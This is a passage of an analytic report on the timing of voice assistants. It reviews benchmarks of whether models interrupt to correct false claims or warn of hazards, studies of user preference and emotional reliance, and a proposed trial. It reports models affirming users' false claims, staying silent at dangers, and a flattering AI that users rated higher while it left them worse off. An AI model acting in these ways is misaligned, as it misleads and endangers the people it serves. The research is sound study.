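Peng and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the problems but had no good moment to speak, by adding 1.5 seconds of silence after each key sentence. Moshi then spoke after 21 percent of false claims and 21 percent of hazards, compared with 12 percent of neutral remarks. This was the only clear sign in these checks that content affected when a model spoke. PersonaPlex spoke about equally often after false claims (79 percent), hazards (82 percent) and neutral remarks (83 percent). When the researchers kept the natural pauses in the synthetic speech, neither model responded much differently to the three kinds of sentence.

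The models might also have stayed silent because they had not been asked to interrupt. In another experiment, the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt "straight away" if they said anything wrong. PersonaPlex then spoke after 10 percent of false claims and 9 percent of neutral remarks, while Moshi spoke after 8 percent of false claims and 11 percent of neutral remarks. A similar request about unsafe actions was no more effective, with both models speaking after 7 percent of hazards and 6 percent of neutral remarks. Without the request, PersonaPlex had spoken after 16 percent of hazards, so if anything it became less likely to speak.

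Finally, the researchers stopped the monologue after the key sentence and left ten seconds of silence, so the model only had to say something useful, without needing to interrupt. PersonaPlex spoke in nearly every trial. Moshi spoke after 41 percent of false claims and 48 percent of hazards. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then assessed the replies.

| What the judge looked for | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
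|---|---|---|
| A relevant answer to a direct question | 74% | 82% |
| The word the speaker couldn't recall | 26% | 36% |
| Any challenge, correction or doubt after a false claim | 14% | 15% |
| A warning or a safer suggestion after a hazard | 4% | 7% |

Most of the other replies to false claims and hazards continued the topic, and those to false claims often treated the claims as true.

In the tablets conversation, a model that behaved like this would wait for the user to finish, even after hearing "six a day", and then probably help them plan around six tablets a day.

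### Missing the problem, or staying silent about it

A model can become more inclined to speak without actually speaking. Peng and colleagues looked for this in the text tokens that Moshi and PersonaPlex choose in every frame. Besides padding, these include a marker for the end of padding, so the probability that the model is about to produce a word is

P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding)

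The researchers averaged this over the two seconds after the key sentence and compared it with the neutral version. A direct question raised it by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. Silence raised it by 6 points in Moshi and 30 in PersonaPlex, so the measure does respond to things that make these models talk. False claims lowered it by 3 points in Moshi and 2 in PersonaPlex, so the models showed no sign of being about to correct the speaker. The published check doesn't include hazards.

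This leaves open whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it and stay silent. The probability measures how likely a model is to talk, and a model could detect a false claim without that probability rising. The replies after the monologue stopped don't answer this either, because a model may go along with a claim that it would reject if asked directly.

Researchers could ask the model right after the key sentence whether anything the speaker said was wrong. If it answers correctly, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. Researchers could also train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the false versions from the neutral ones, although a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. A model that can't recognise the danger needs more knowledge or help from a stronger model, while one that recognises it but stays silent needs different training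 in when to speak.

### Models trained with timing rewards

The timing rewards that Ohashi and colleagues used for Moshi and PersonaPlex gave no credit for warnings, so they might have taught the models to ignore danger. The results of Peng and colleagues seem at first to support this. PersonaPlex spoke after 16 percent of hazards before reward training and 4 percent after it, and Moshi's rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent.

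But reward training also made PersonaPlex quieter in general. It spoke after 1 percent of neutral remarks, down from 10, and after 56 percent of silences, down from 83. This general quietness could explain most of the 12-point fall after hazards, since the rate after neutral remarks fell by 9 points. The remaining 3-point difference is too small to interpret with 200 trials.

The change in Moshi looks more selective, because the reward-trained version still spoke after 15 percent of questions and was more likely than the original to speak after a silence. But it also responded to fewer requests and rhetorical questions, and the original figures combine two variants of Moshi, only one of which has a reward-trained version in the comparison. Reward training seems to have left the models even less likely to speak when a warning is needed, though it probably didn't destroy a working ability to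 warn people, since the original models hardly had one.

### Interrupting before there is a reason

Dong and colleagues' test of eight conversational actions includes 400 clips in which the model should interrupt. In half, the user needs help, such as choosing between several travel recommendations. In the other half, the user describes something dangerous at home or in a car, such as typing an address into the GPS while driving. A model passes the first stage of scoring if it starts saying something substantive at any time before the last second of the user's speech. It passes the second if GPT-5.4 judges that it gave the help or warning the user needed.

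The last column of the table combines the two stages, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Interrupted | Useful interruptions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 67.5% | 0 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 36.8% | 0 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 29.2% | 0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 25.5% | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9.8% | 7 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 8.8% | 3 |
| FLM-Audio | 2.8% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 2.2% | 6 |
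| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.8% | 1 |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 0 |

Moshi interrupted far more often than any other model, but none of its interruptions were useful. Its median interruption came four seconds before the user's words gave a reason to interrupt. Counting none as useful is a little harsh, because the test stops the user's audio once a model takes over, so a model that interrupts early never receives the audio that reveals the problem. But in the safety clips, Moshi's median interruption was only 0.28 seconds early. None of its 92 interruptions there addressed the danger, though many probably came late enough to do so.

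The four commercial models had the opposite problem. Together they made ten useful interruptions in 1,600 trials, none of them in a safety clip. Their silence is easier to defend in the help clips. Someone struggling to choose a holiday loses little if the assistant lets them finish, so an interruption may not be worth it under the earlier decision rule. The same wait could endanger a driver who is reaching for the GPS.

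### Spotting mistakes on video

*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, October 2026), which tests whether models respond at the right time to what they see and hear, seems to give a much more encouraging result. In 164 clips, the model receives a standing instruction and then a first-person video of somebody making a mistake in a practical task. A reply is on time if it starts after the mistake begins and before the mistaken action ends. In 50 other cases, a speaker gradually reveals a risk, and the model has to respond in the silence between two of the speaker's utterances.

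A separate score for quality gives the share of replies that GPT-5.6 Terra judged to have done what the moment required.

| Model | On time, video mistakes | Quality, video mistakes | On time, spoken risks | Quality, spoken risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 65% | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime | 100% | 51% | 20% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 90% | 60% | 21% | 61% |
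| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 19% |

Permission to interrupt may not be enough to make GPT-Realtime-2.1 intervene reliably, because it is a turn-based model and something has to trigger its replies. When Thinking Machines Lab asked the slightly older GPT-Realtime-2 to count repeated exercises in videos, the model stayed silent or gave wrong answers. On DIVE's counting task, which draws partly on the same collection of videos, GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded on time in 60 percent of cases.

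A difference this large suggests that the two tests prompted the models differently, though the newer version may also be better. Chen and colleagues write that they followed each model's native streaming protocol, but they don't explain what made a turn-based model speak during a video. If their program requested a reply at set moments, the 100 percent score largely measures the program's timing. The score also covers only moments that call for a reply, so a model that commented on everything could do well. The published results don't include a false-alarm rate.

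The low figure for spoken risks also needs care. Some of those moments call for an ordinary answer or an acknowledgement that a plan is safe, and a slow model may take longer to start speaking than the silence between two utterances lasts. The two tasks differ in instructions, input and time allowed, so the gap between 100 and 20 percent can't show how much a standing instruction helps. The quality scores are more informative, and suggest that GPT-Realtime-2.1 can often identify a practical mistake or a risk when it does reply. Failure to understand therefore probably doesn't explain all of its silence elsewhere.

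### Asking a model to interrupt

*Instruct-FD* tests standing permission more directly. Each model receives an instruction to interrupt in a particular situation, such as when the user contradicts something they said earlier, and to listen otherwise. It then hears a short conversation in which that situation occurs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges from a timed transcript whether the model followed the instruction. The test covers five situations that call for an interruption, with 24 conversations for each. That makes 144 trials per situation across the six models tested.

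For comparison, 11 people listened to the conversations and decided about every two seconds whether the model should murmur, interrupt or keep listening.

| What the user does | Models that interrupted as instructed | People who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| States a false fact and reasons from it | 9 of 144 | 95% |
| Makes plans based on a dangerous false belief | 9 of 144 | 63% |
| Contradicts something they said earlier | 2 of 144 | 87% |
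| Stalls while practising a talk or an interview answer | 21 of 144 | 67% |
| Can't recall a word | 11 of 144 | 95% |

The third situation is the closest to the tablets conversation. Even with an explicit instruction to interrupt, the models did so correctly only twice.

Of the six models, Moshi scored highest, at 11.7 percent, and MiniCPM-o lowest, at 1.7 percent. PersonaPlex followed the instruction in 12 of its 120 trials. The user was stalling in 11 of those 12, which fits the model's tendency to speak during silences.

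The researchers also ran the same conversations without the instruction. Adding it changed the models' success rates by between −5 and +9.2 percentage points. Only Fun-Audio-Chat, which rose from 0 to 9.2 percent, showed a statistically significant improvement. People's success rate rose by 36.5 points, from about 45 to 81 percent. People therefore often thought an interruption was wrong unless they knew somebody wanted one, which is some evidence that permission currently affects human listeners' responses more than these models' responses.

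The people had an easier task because they only had to choose an action, not produce the words in time. The judge may also have missed some of the models' successes. In a check of 30 interruption trials, human reviewers found four successes. The judge marked only two of those as successes, and it wrongly marked one failure as a success. The models' true rates could be somewhat higher, but not close to the human ones.

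Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the test, could follow some instructions about timing. Instructing it to murmur at certain moments raised its success rate from 7.5 to 50 percent. It then succeeded every time the user paused after a check-in such as "you know?" but never when it had to murmur between clauses of continuous speech. Gemini relied on a system on Google's servers to detect pauses, so it may have processed the instruction correctly but been unable to respond before the user paused.

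*FLEXI*, from September 2025, supports the same conclusion. It describes emergencies to a model and measures whether the model interrupts and, on a scale from 0 to 5, how well its reply recognises the emergency. The published method does not mention an instruction to interrupt. Moshi interrupted in 39 percent of cases but scored only 0.81 for recognition. Gemini 2.5 had the highest recognition score, though still a poor one at 2.19, and was one of two models that never interrupted.

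The best results for instructed interruption come from two internal tests, TimeSpeak and CueSpeak, that Thinking Machines Lab built and ran on its own model. In TimeSpeak, the user asks the model to speak at particular times, such as to remind them to breathe in and out every four seconds. In CueSpeak, the user asks the model to speak in response to a cue, such as to give the right word in the original language whenever they switch to another one. An AI judge gives credit only if a reply has both the right meaning and the right timing.

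The company's model scored 64.7 percent on TimeSpeak and 81.7 percent on CueSpeak, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 4.3 and 2.9 percent. Much of this gap comes from how the tests are designed, since a model can't get full marks on CueSpeak without talking at the same time as the user. The comparison therefore shows that a full-duplex model can do something a turn-based one can't, but not that it has better judgement. A switch of language is also easier to detect than a wrong dose, and the user has told the model exactly what to listen for.

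### Why the models stay silent

Part of the explanation is that turn-based models can't interrupt. *Instruct-FD* leaves out OpenAI's GPT-Realtime because its interface doesn't let the model control turn-taking by itself. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted a few times in the test by Dong and colleagues, possibly because its detector mistook a pause for the end of a turn.

This can't explain the silence of Moshi and PersonaPlex, which can talk at any moment and often do. But they could be unable to intervene because they don't understand enough of what they hear. Their poor replies after the user stopped talking are consistent with that, and both are small models by current standards.

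Lack of permission explains much less. Most of the models behaved almost the same after researchers gave them permission to interrupt, in speech or in a written instruction. Permission could still matter for a model that can interrupt but is cautious about doing so, though these tests give little sign that any of the open models is like that.

The most plausible reason that models technically free to interrupt fail to do so when it matters is a lack of training. Telephone conversations between strangers contain few urgent warnings, and the timing rewards developers have published give no credit for one. Dong and colleagues also found that models tend to do well at the actions their developers trained. Raon-SpeechChat had special training in backchannels and BayLing-Duplex in handling users' interruptions, but neither learned to interrupt usefully. Thinking Machines Lab's results on CueSpeak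 suggest that a model can learn to interrupt on a cue.

These explanations can be true together, and only an experiment can separate them properly. Developers could train one copy of a full-duplex model on conversations in which a listener interrupts to warn someone, and another on equally lively conversations without warnings. If the first copy spoke up more than the second after hazards but not after neutral remarks, the original model had lacked the right training. If it spoke up more after both, it would only have learned to interrupt more often, whether or not there was a hazard.

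### Products these tests don't cover

None of the five outside tests includes GPT-Live-1. Dong and colleagues tested commercial models between September 6 and 13, 2026, the same month OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. The results for GPT-Realtime-2.1 are a poor guide to how GPT-Live-1 would perform, because GPT-Live-1 has no separate turn detector. Not having one removes an obstacle to timely warnings, but Moshi's results show that this alone doesn't ensure them.

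The tests also leave out SeedRealtime, a full-duplex model from ByteDance that takes in both sound and video. Thinking Machines Lab's model appears only in the company's own results. Chen and colleagues mention both models but don't test them. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live came out too late for any of these studies.

Peng and colleagues have published their 40 monologues, the models' outputs and their evaluation code, so outsiders with access to one of these products could play it the monologues and measure when it speaks and whether it gives a warning. They would need the developer's help to check the token probabilities.

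## What users prefer and what is good for them

A developer who trains a model that warns people in time still has to find out whether it is better than the old version. The easiest way is to let people talk to both and ask which they prefer. People judge some kinds of timing well, because they notice at once when an assistant cuts them off, but they are poor judges of a mistake that nobody pointed out to them.

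### Four measures of good timing

Which timing is better can depend on whether an assistant is judged by use and ratings or by how well it prepares the user for a later task. Suppose someone is practising Spanish aloud for a job interview in three weeks and keeps using the wrong past tense. One version of the assistant interrupts with the right form. Another waits for each answer to end and then asks the next question. The learner spends more time with the version that waits and rates it higher. Then the interviewer misunderstands a story because of the tense, and the learner wishes the assistant had interrupted.

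| Measure | How to apply it to timing | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What users choose in the moment | Record whether they keep talking, come back the next day or turn interruptions off | People also stay out of habit and leave because they have finished |
| What they say they like | Collect ratings after a conversation, or votes between two versions | Nobody marks down an assistant for a mistake they never noticed |
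| What they would endorse on reflection | Play them the moment again later, with the facts that have since come out, and ask what the assistant should have done | Hindsight makes a correct warning look more obvious than it was |
| How their lives go | Count the mistakes they act on, test their skills without the assistant, and track reliance and loneliness | Results take months, and many other things affect them |

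Users' choices may not show what they like, even when the issue is as simple as a delay. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Congestion at the companies running the models sometimes slowed the answers. Across 324,029 conversations, the delays had no detectable effect on the votes, which compare two answers and so can't reflect a delay that slows both. But each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

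Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks and a chatbot that began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and useful, but the delay didn't change how they used the chatbot. Participants had tasks to finish and couldn't easily leave, which probably explains part of the difference.

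Both studies used text, where a wait of nine seconds is less awkward than in speech. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, a 2025 study of animated conversation partners, found that slower replies made people feel less engaged, rate the agents as less competent and feel less inclined to talk to them again. But some participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), which tested chatbots that display their thinking, believed that the chatbot was pausing to consider their emotional needs. People's reaction to a delay seems to depend a good deal on what they think is causing it.

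### What a ten-minute conversation can show

In OpenAI's comparisons, people strongly preferred both GPT-Live and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced Voice Mode. They had matched conversations of five to ten minutes and judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow, how natural each conversation felt and which they preferred overall. The text of the announcement doesn't give percentages or the number of participants.

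A test like this works well for finding frequent annoyances, but rare mistakes hardly affect the result. Someone who pauses several times in every turn will notice within a minute or two that a system keeps cutting in, and their dislike is a good reason to change the system.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two versions of an assistant that are identical except that one interrupts when it suspects a serious mistake. It interrupts in 40 of the conversations and is right in 20 of them. In the other 960, the two versions behave alike, so the votes split evenly. Even if people vote against the interrupting version in 30 of the 40 conversations, the silent version wins by only 510 votes to 490, well within the margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer would conclude that users have no preference, and might well release the version that left 20 serious mistakes uncorrected.

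The example understates the test's weaknesses, because it assumes that people at least experience the useful interruptions, even if they dislike some of them. A person who talks only to the silent version never finds out that it missed something. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether users would stop checking labels because the assistant usually speaks up, or tire of murmurs that seemed attentive on the first day.

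Raters can also mistake good delivery for good content. The French website sometimes saved money by showing a stored answer all at once instead of generating a new one that appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. These texts won 57 percent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them superficial or incorrect more often when they appeared all at once. This particular effect doesn't apply to voice assistants, because speech is always gradual, but GPT-Live's smoother timing may similarly have made its answers seem smarter.

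### How a pleasant assistant could serve people badly

A voice assistant that never interrupts will probably seem polite, but it will let some mistakes stand. In tests, several current models gave no useful response to most of the hazards audible to them. The claim about politeness is conjecture. Badly timed interruptions annoy people, but nobody has had people use two assistants for weeks, one that corrects them mid-sentence and one that doesn't, to see which they keep. Many language learners might choose the one that corrects them.

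An assistant that fills every silence could also take away time the user needs to think. The closest evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. An AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong. Some people got the suggestion with a simple explanation. Others used designs that pushed them to think before accepting it, including one that made them wait 30 seconds.

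When the AI was wrong, people given the simple explanation identified the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people using designs that pushed them to think. People working without AI got it right 49 percent of the time. People who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse on these questions. The same pattern would be worrying in voice assistants, but the study can't show that waiting produced the benefit, because the designs that pushed people to think didn't differ significantly from each other. On average, people didn't like these more demanding designs significantly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78).

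If a student stops halfway through an equation and the assistant supplies the next step after half a second, the student has no chance to find it. This seems likely to matter, but nobody has tested it with a voice assistant. Students also may not prefer an assistant that answers this quickly, since it often irritates people when somebody finishes their sentences.

The third worry is that people will be encouraged to rely on an assistant that listens warmly. Researchers have tested a similar idea, and the results don't fit the simplest version of this worry.

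### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

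The table shows how the voice groups compared with the text group at the end, for people of the same age and gender who had started with the same scores and talked for the same time each day. The last column shows the difference associated with talking one standard deviation longer.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice | Engaging voice | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
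| Socialising with people (0–5) | No clear difference | +0.03, which may be chance | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use, such as losing sleep over it (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

People in the engaging-voice group were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences between the groups were all small, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and most participants had started near the bottom of that scale. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot most. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text.

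Comparing people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time may also make the voices look less harmful than they are. The text group spent 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. If longer use makes people more dependent, a voice that keeps them talking causes harm that this comparison leaves out. But people chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes, so the study can't establish whether long conversations make people lonely or loneliness leads them to talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and people who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

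According to an appendix, both voices in the study ran on Advanced Voice Mode and differed only in a written instruction, which told one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other "formal, composed, and efficient". The study therefore compares personalities, and it doesn't show what would happen if an assistant interrupted less or murmured more.

Fang and colleagues mention timing once. An AI classifier judged that the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries, for instance by not giving them space, in about 14 percent of its messages, compared with 3 percent for text. They suggest that voice users may get cut off before they have formed their thoughts, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

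### Later evidence on reliance

Ordinary usage data can be misleading. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional content on 398,707 real conversations. Most of the classifiers triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the randomised study, however, text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations.

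People who want to talk about their feelings may choose voice, which would explain why the difference disappeared when researchers chose for them. The studies also counted differently, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The analysis of real use counted a whole conversation if any message qualified, whereas Fang and colleagues counted individual messages. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so a serious problem for a few people might not show up in an average over all users.

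A finding from the same 28-day study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), complicates all four measures. Participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a person or both about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who said they would choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points, while it hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal ones. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations very probably caused the shift. However, Shi and colleagues didn't track whom people actually turned to. If the way an assistant listens has a similar effect, which nobody has tested, then long-term users' answers about how it should listen partly reflect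 preferences that using the assistant has shaped.

Chatbots don't always form habits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day, and asked four weeks after the study whether they had carried on. Only 14 of 65 chatbot users had, compared with 40 of 65 word game players. The participants hadn't sought out a companion, so the result is weak evidence about people who do, but it suggests that a warm, responsive chatbot isn't necessarily hard to give up.

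### What experiments on flattery add

The clearest evidence that people can prefer an AI that serves them worse concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. One version tended to affirm what the user had done and the other didn't. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

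In a second experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict in which others had judged the main character in the wrong. Flattery had a larger effect in this experiment, raising people's sense of being right by two points. When *Science* published the work in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

The invented conflicts give the clearest evidence of whether flattery left users worse off, because independent readers had already decided who was at fault. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the user's side of the story, and some users may have been right not to apologise. Both experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions. Even so, they show that users can give higher ratings to an AI that makes them surer of themselves when they have reason to be less sure.

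Some of this should carry over to timing. A user who describes a quarrel unfairly and hears "mhm, yeah" throughout is being mildly affirmed, and a developer who trains on ratings could reinforce this without meaning to. But flattery puts the harmful message into words, whereas an assistant that waits can still answer honestly once the user finishes. People also have better reasons to dislike interruptions than to dislike disagreement, because even a correct interruption can make them lose their thread. Users' preference for finishing their sentences is usually a good guide to what helps them, except in the rare moments when waiting does harm.

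The flattery experiments therefore make it more plausible that the timing users like can differ from the timing that benefits them, but they can't show how often this happens. Results about tone carry over to timing even less well. A warmer personality didn't make people more dependent on ChatGPT than text did, but that isn't enough to show whether better-timed murmurs will.

### GPT-Live's scores for emotional reliance

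Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI tested it for what the company calls emotional reliance. Higher scores are better, and the score seems to be the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, which is how the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines an earlier test of the same name.

| Test prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
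|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

On the real prompts, the failure rate of the full-size model rose from 12 to 18 percent. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and notes that it isn't statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-Live is worse, but it doesn't show that the two are equal either. If the test treated the two sets of replies as independent, an increase of this size would have been significant with more than about 270 prompts, so OpenAI probably used fewer, and a real decline could easily have gone undetected.

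The choice of prompts should also have favoured the new model. OpenAI built the set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not been giving ideal responses, so a different model of the same quality would probably do somewhat better on them.

The synthetic prompts show a large improvement. OpenAI wrote them from its own policies, and says good results on them show that safety training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but that these results may not carry over to real use. Real conversations have longer histories, more ambiguity and users who keep pushing. Since people come to rely on an assistant over many conversations, the real prompts are probably the better guide, despite the uncertainty.

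Neither test measures whether anyone came to rely on GPT-Live. Both grade replies, so a model could score 1.00 even if its patient listening persuaded a lonely user to stop phoning friends. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised to measure and monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, building on the work with MIT. It didn't specify what it would measure or when it would publish the results. If OpenAI only follows people who chose to use voice, its results will have the same problem as the usage data that made voice look much more emotional than text.

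### Overruling users for their own good

Adults can judge for themselves how they want to be spoken to, and a company that claims to know better may be presenting its own interests as their wellbeing. This is a fair objection to anyone who suggests that users like the wrong thing, and the evidence strengthens it, because the measured effects on wellbeing are small and sometimes in an unexpected direction.

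A company can't avoid choosing an assistant's timing, because the assistant needs a default before the user has stated a preference. Choosing the version that users preferred in a ten-minute test is also a decision about what matters.

In many cases, too, the conflict is between what the user wants and what is good for them, not between the user and the company. The Spanish learner wanted a pleasant conversation and didn't know what they were giving up for it. If they find out and still want no interruptions, the company should leave them alone, for the same reasons that apply to a single warning.

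The complaint is valid against a company that only imagines what users would endorse. Such a company can justify almost anything by claiming that users would thank it later, if it never asks them. A company that makes this argument should have to show that real users mostly agreed with what the assistant did, after seeing both its actions and what happened next. It should show those users the needless interruptions as well as the useful ones, since almost everyone will approve of a warning that turned out to be right.

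The complaint is also strong when a company wants to ration something that users enjoy. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone spends more time with it, and encourage them to see other people. Their own results are a reason for caution, because the heavy users who did worst had the formal, distant voice. A lonely person might also feel rejected by the change. Shi and colleagues propose only that the system remind people to reach out to others, which leaves the choice with the user.

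### A trial of timing alone

No published study has randomised the timing of a voice assistant and followed people for long enough to learn how it affected them. Tan and colleagues came closest by changing only the delay, but they used text instead of voice and studied each person for a single session.

The hard part is changing only the timing. Telling one group's assistant to be patient would also alter its wording, a problem Fang and colleagues acknowledge with their own written instructions. Instead, the assistant could compose a correction as soon as it detects a mistake, and a separate program could decide when to play it. One group would hear it immediately, another at the next possible completion point, and a third after finishing the whole task. All three groups would hear the same words, so each correction would have to make sense even several minutes late ("Earlier you said *fui*,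 and it should be *iba*").

Researchers could also vary how long the assistant waits before an ordinary reply and whether it murmurs. Three timings for corrections and two settings for each of the other two factors would make 12 combinations, and every participant would provide data for all three comparisons.

Every group should get warnings about real danger immediately, so the trial could delay only corrections of minor errors, such as those in grammar, arithmetic or dates. To test delayed warnings about serious hazards, the researchers would need a simulation, such as a kitchen with harmless liquids in the bottles.

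The study by Fang and colleagues gives an idea of the numbers required. Emotional dependence had a standard deviation of 0.73 at the start. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two groups, a trial would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.73² / 0.1² ≈ 840

people in each. Three groups make about 2,500, and if only 39 percent completed the trial, as in the earlier study, it would have to enrol around 6,500. Adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce this. Mistakes would be much easier to study. If only one daily conversation in ten contained one, each group would still produce more than 2,000 in four weeks.

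To measure learning, the researchers would test people without the assistant at the start, after a month and again some months later. To measure errors, they would check what people finally did, such as the date they booked or the email they sent, because a mistake that someone fixes a minute later matters little. To measure reliance, they would need more than a questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing scales for dependence on AI didn't match people's own reports of feeling dependent. The researchers could also switch the assistant off for three days to see how well people managed, and check whether they went back to it once they were no longer being paid.

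To measure later endorsement, each participant would listen to a random selection of their own conversations three months later and say what the assistant should have done each time. The selection would include false alarms and missed mistakes in the proportions in which they occurred. Participants would also answer similar questions before the trial, so the researchers could tell whether a month with one kind of timing had changed what participants wanted.

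The main analysis should compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for how long people talked, because timing may affect people partly by keeping them talking. If people who hear corrections at once rate the assistant lower every week, but make fewer mistakes and later endorse most of the interruptions, then a developer who tunes the assistant on ratings is making it worse. If the ratings agree with the later results, ten-minute tests are good enough for most decisions about timing, and developers can avoid the cost of a long trial.

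## Who decides how readily the assistant speaks

Timing that helps a language learner may be wrong for a driver, so even a perfect trial couldn't find one setting that suits every assistant. OpenAI sells GPT-Live-1 to both Speak and Yelp. Speak's language learners need time to find their words, while people who call Yelp's phone agent to make reservations or order food probably want to finish quickly.

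Suppose the user says "I'm not sure" and then falls silent for four seconds. The table gives one reasonable view of what an assistant in each of four roles should do in this situation and two others. No study has tested these choices.

| Role | After four seconds of silence | When the user says something false | When the user is in immediate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Keep waiting, since the student may be working it out | Let the student finish, then give a hint | Interrupt |
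| Job interviewer | Wait a little longer, then rephrase the question | Say nothing, or ask about it later | Interrupt |
| Crisis-line helper | Say "I'm still here" without asking anything | Let it go unless it affects the caller's safety | Ask about it at once, calmly |
| Driving aid | Say nothing | Correct it only if it affects the journey | Warn in as few words as possible |

A driver's silence needs no reply, because the driver is busy with the road. A caller to a crisis line may take the assistant's silence as a sign that nobody is there, but a quick question could push them to talk before they are ready. An interviewer who corrected a candidate's mistake would give away an answer the candidate was supposed to know.

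### Whether models can infer timing from a role

Businesses often describe an assistant's role without mentioning timing. A person told to act as a patient tutor would wait longer without further instructions. Mathur and Manocha (2026), in *DuplexSpeechBench-IFEval*, tested whether voice models do the same. They used 240 controlled conversations, covering eight roles that call for contrasting behaviour, to make 1,038 test cases. Each case gives the model one of five kinds of guidance:

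- nothing, which reveals its default behaviour
- explicit rules about when to speak
- a role that only implies such rules
- a role and explicit rules together
- instructions that conflict

A fixed calculation scores how the tested model handles turn-taking, and a separate language model judges whether the tested model's words suit its role. The 11 models tested include GPT-Live-1, which was not included in the earlier tests of warnings.

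Models that could follow an explicit timing rule couldn't reliably infer the same rule from the role they were given. GPT-Live-1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live changed their wording to suit the role but didn't consistently change their timing. Such a model could tell a student to take their time and then interrupt a second later. A business should therefore write out the timing it wants. It should also listen to the recordings, because it would probably miss the problem if it checked only the transcripts.

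In *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) also varied how much they told the model. They gave it a requirement before the conversation, during it or not at all. In 1,290 trials in English and Chinese, the quality of what the 12 systems said often didn't match the quality of their timing. This benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named test by Dong and colleagues.

Mathur and Manocha's most worrying result is that models that resolved harmless conflicts between instructions often failed when a role's safety duties should have overridden an explicit instruction. For example, a driving aid might obey a request not to talk during a podcast even as the car drifts out of its lane. Scoring that silence as a failure assumes that the duty to warn outranks the request, which is a judgement about who has authority over the assistant.

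### Judging silence and overlap by what the speaker wants

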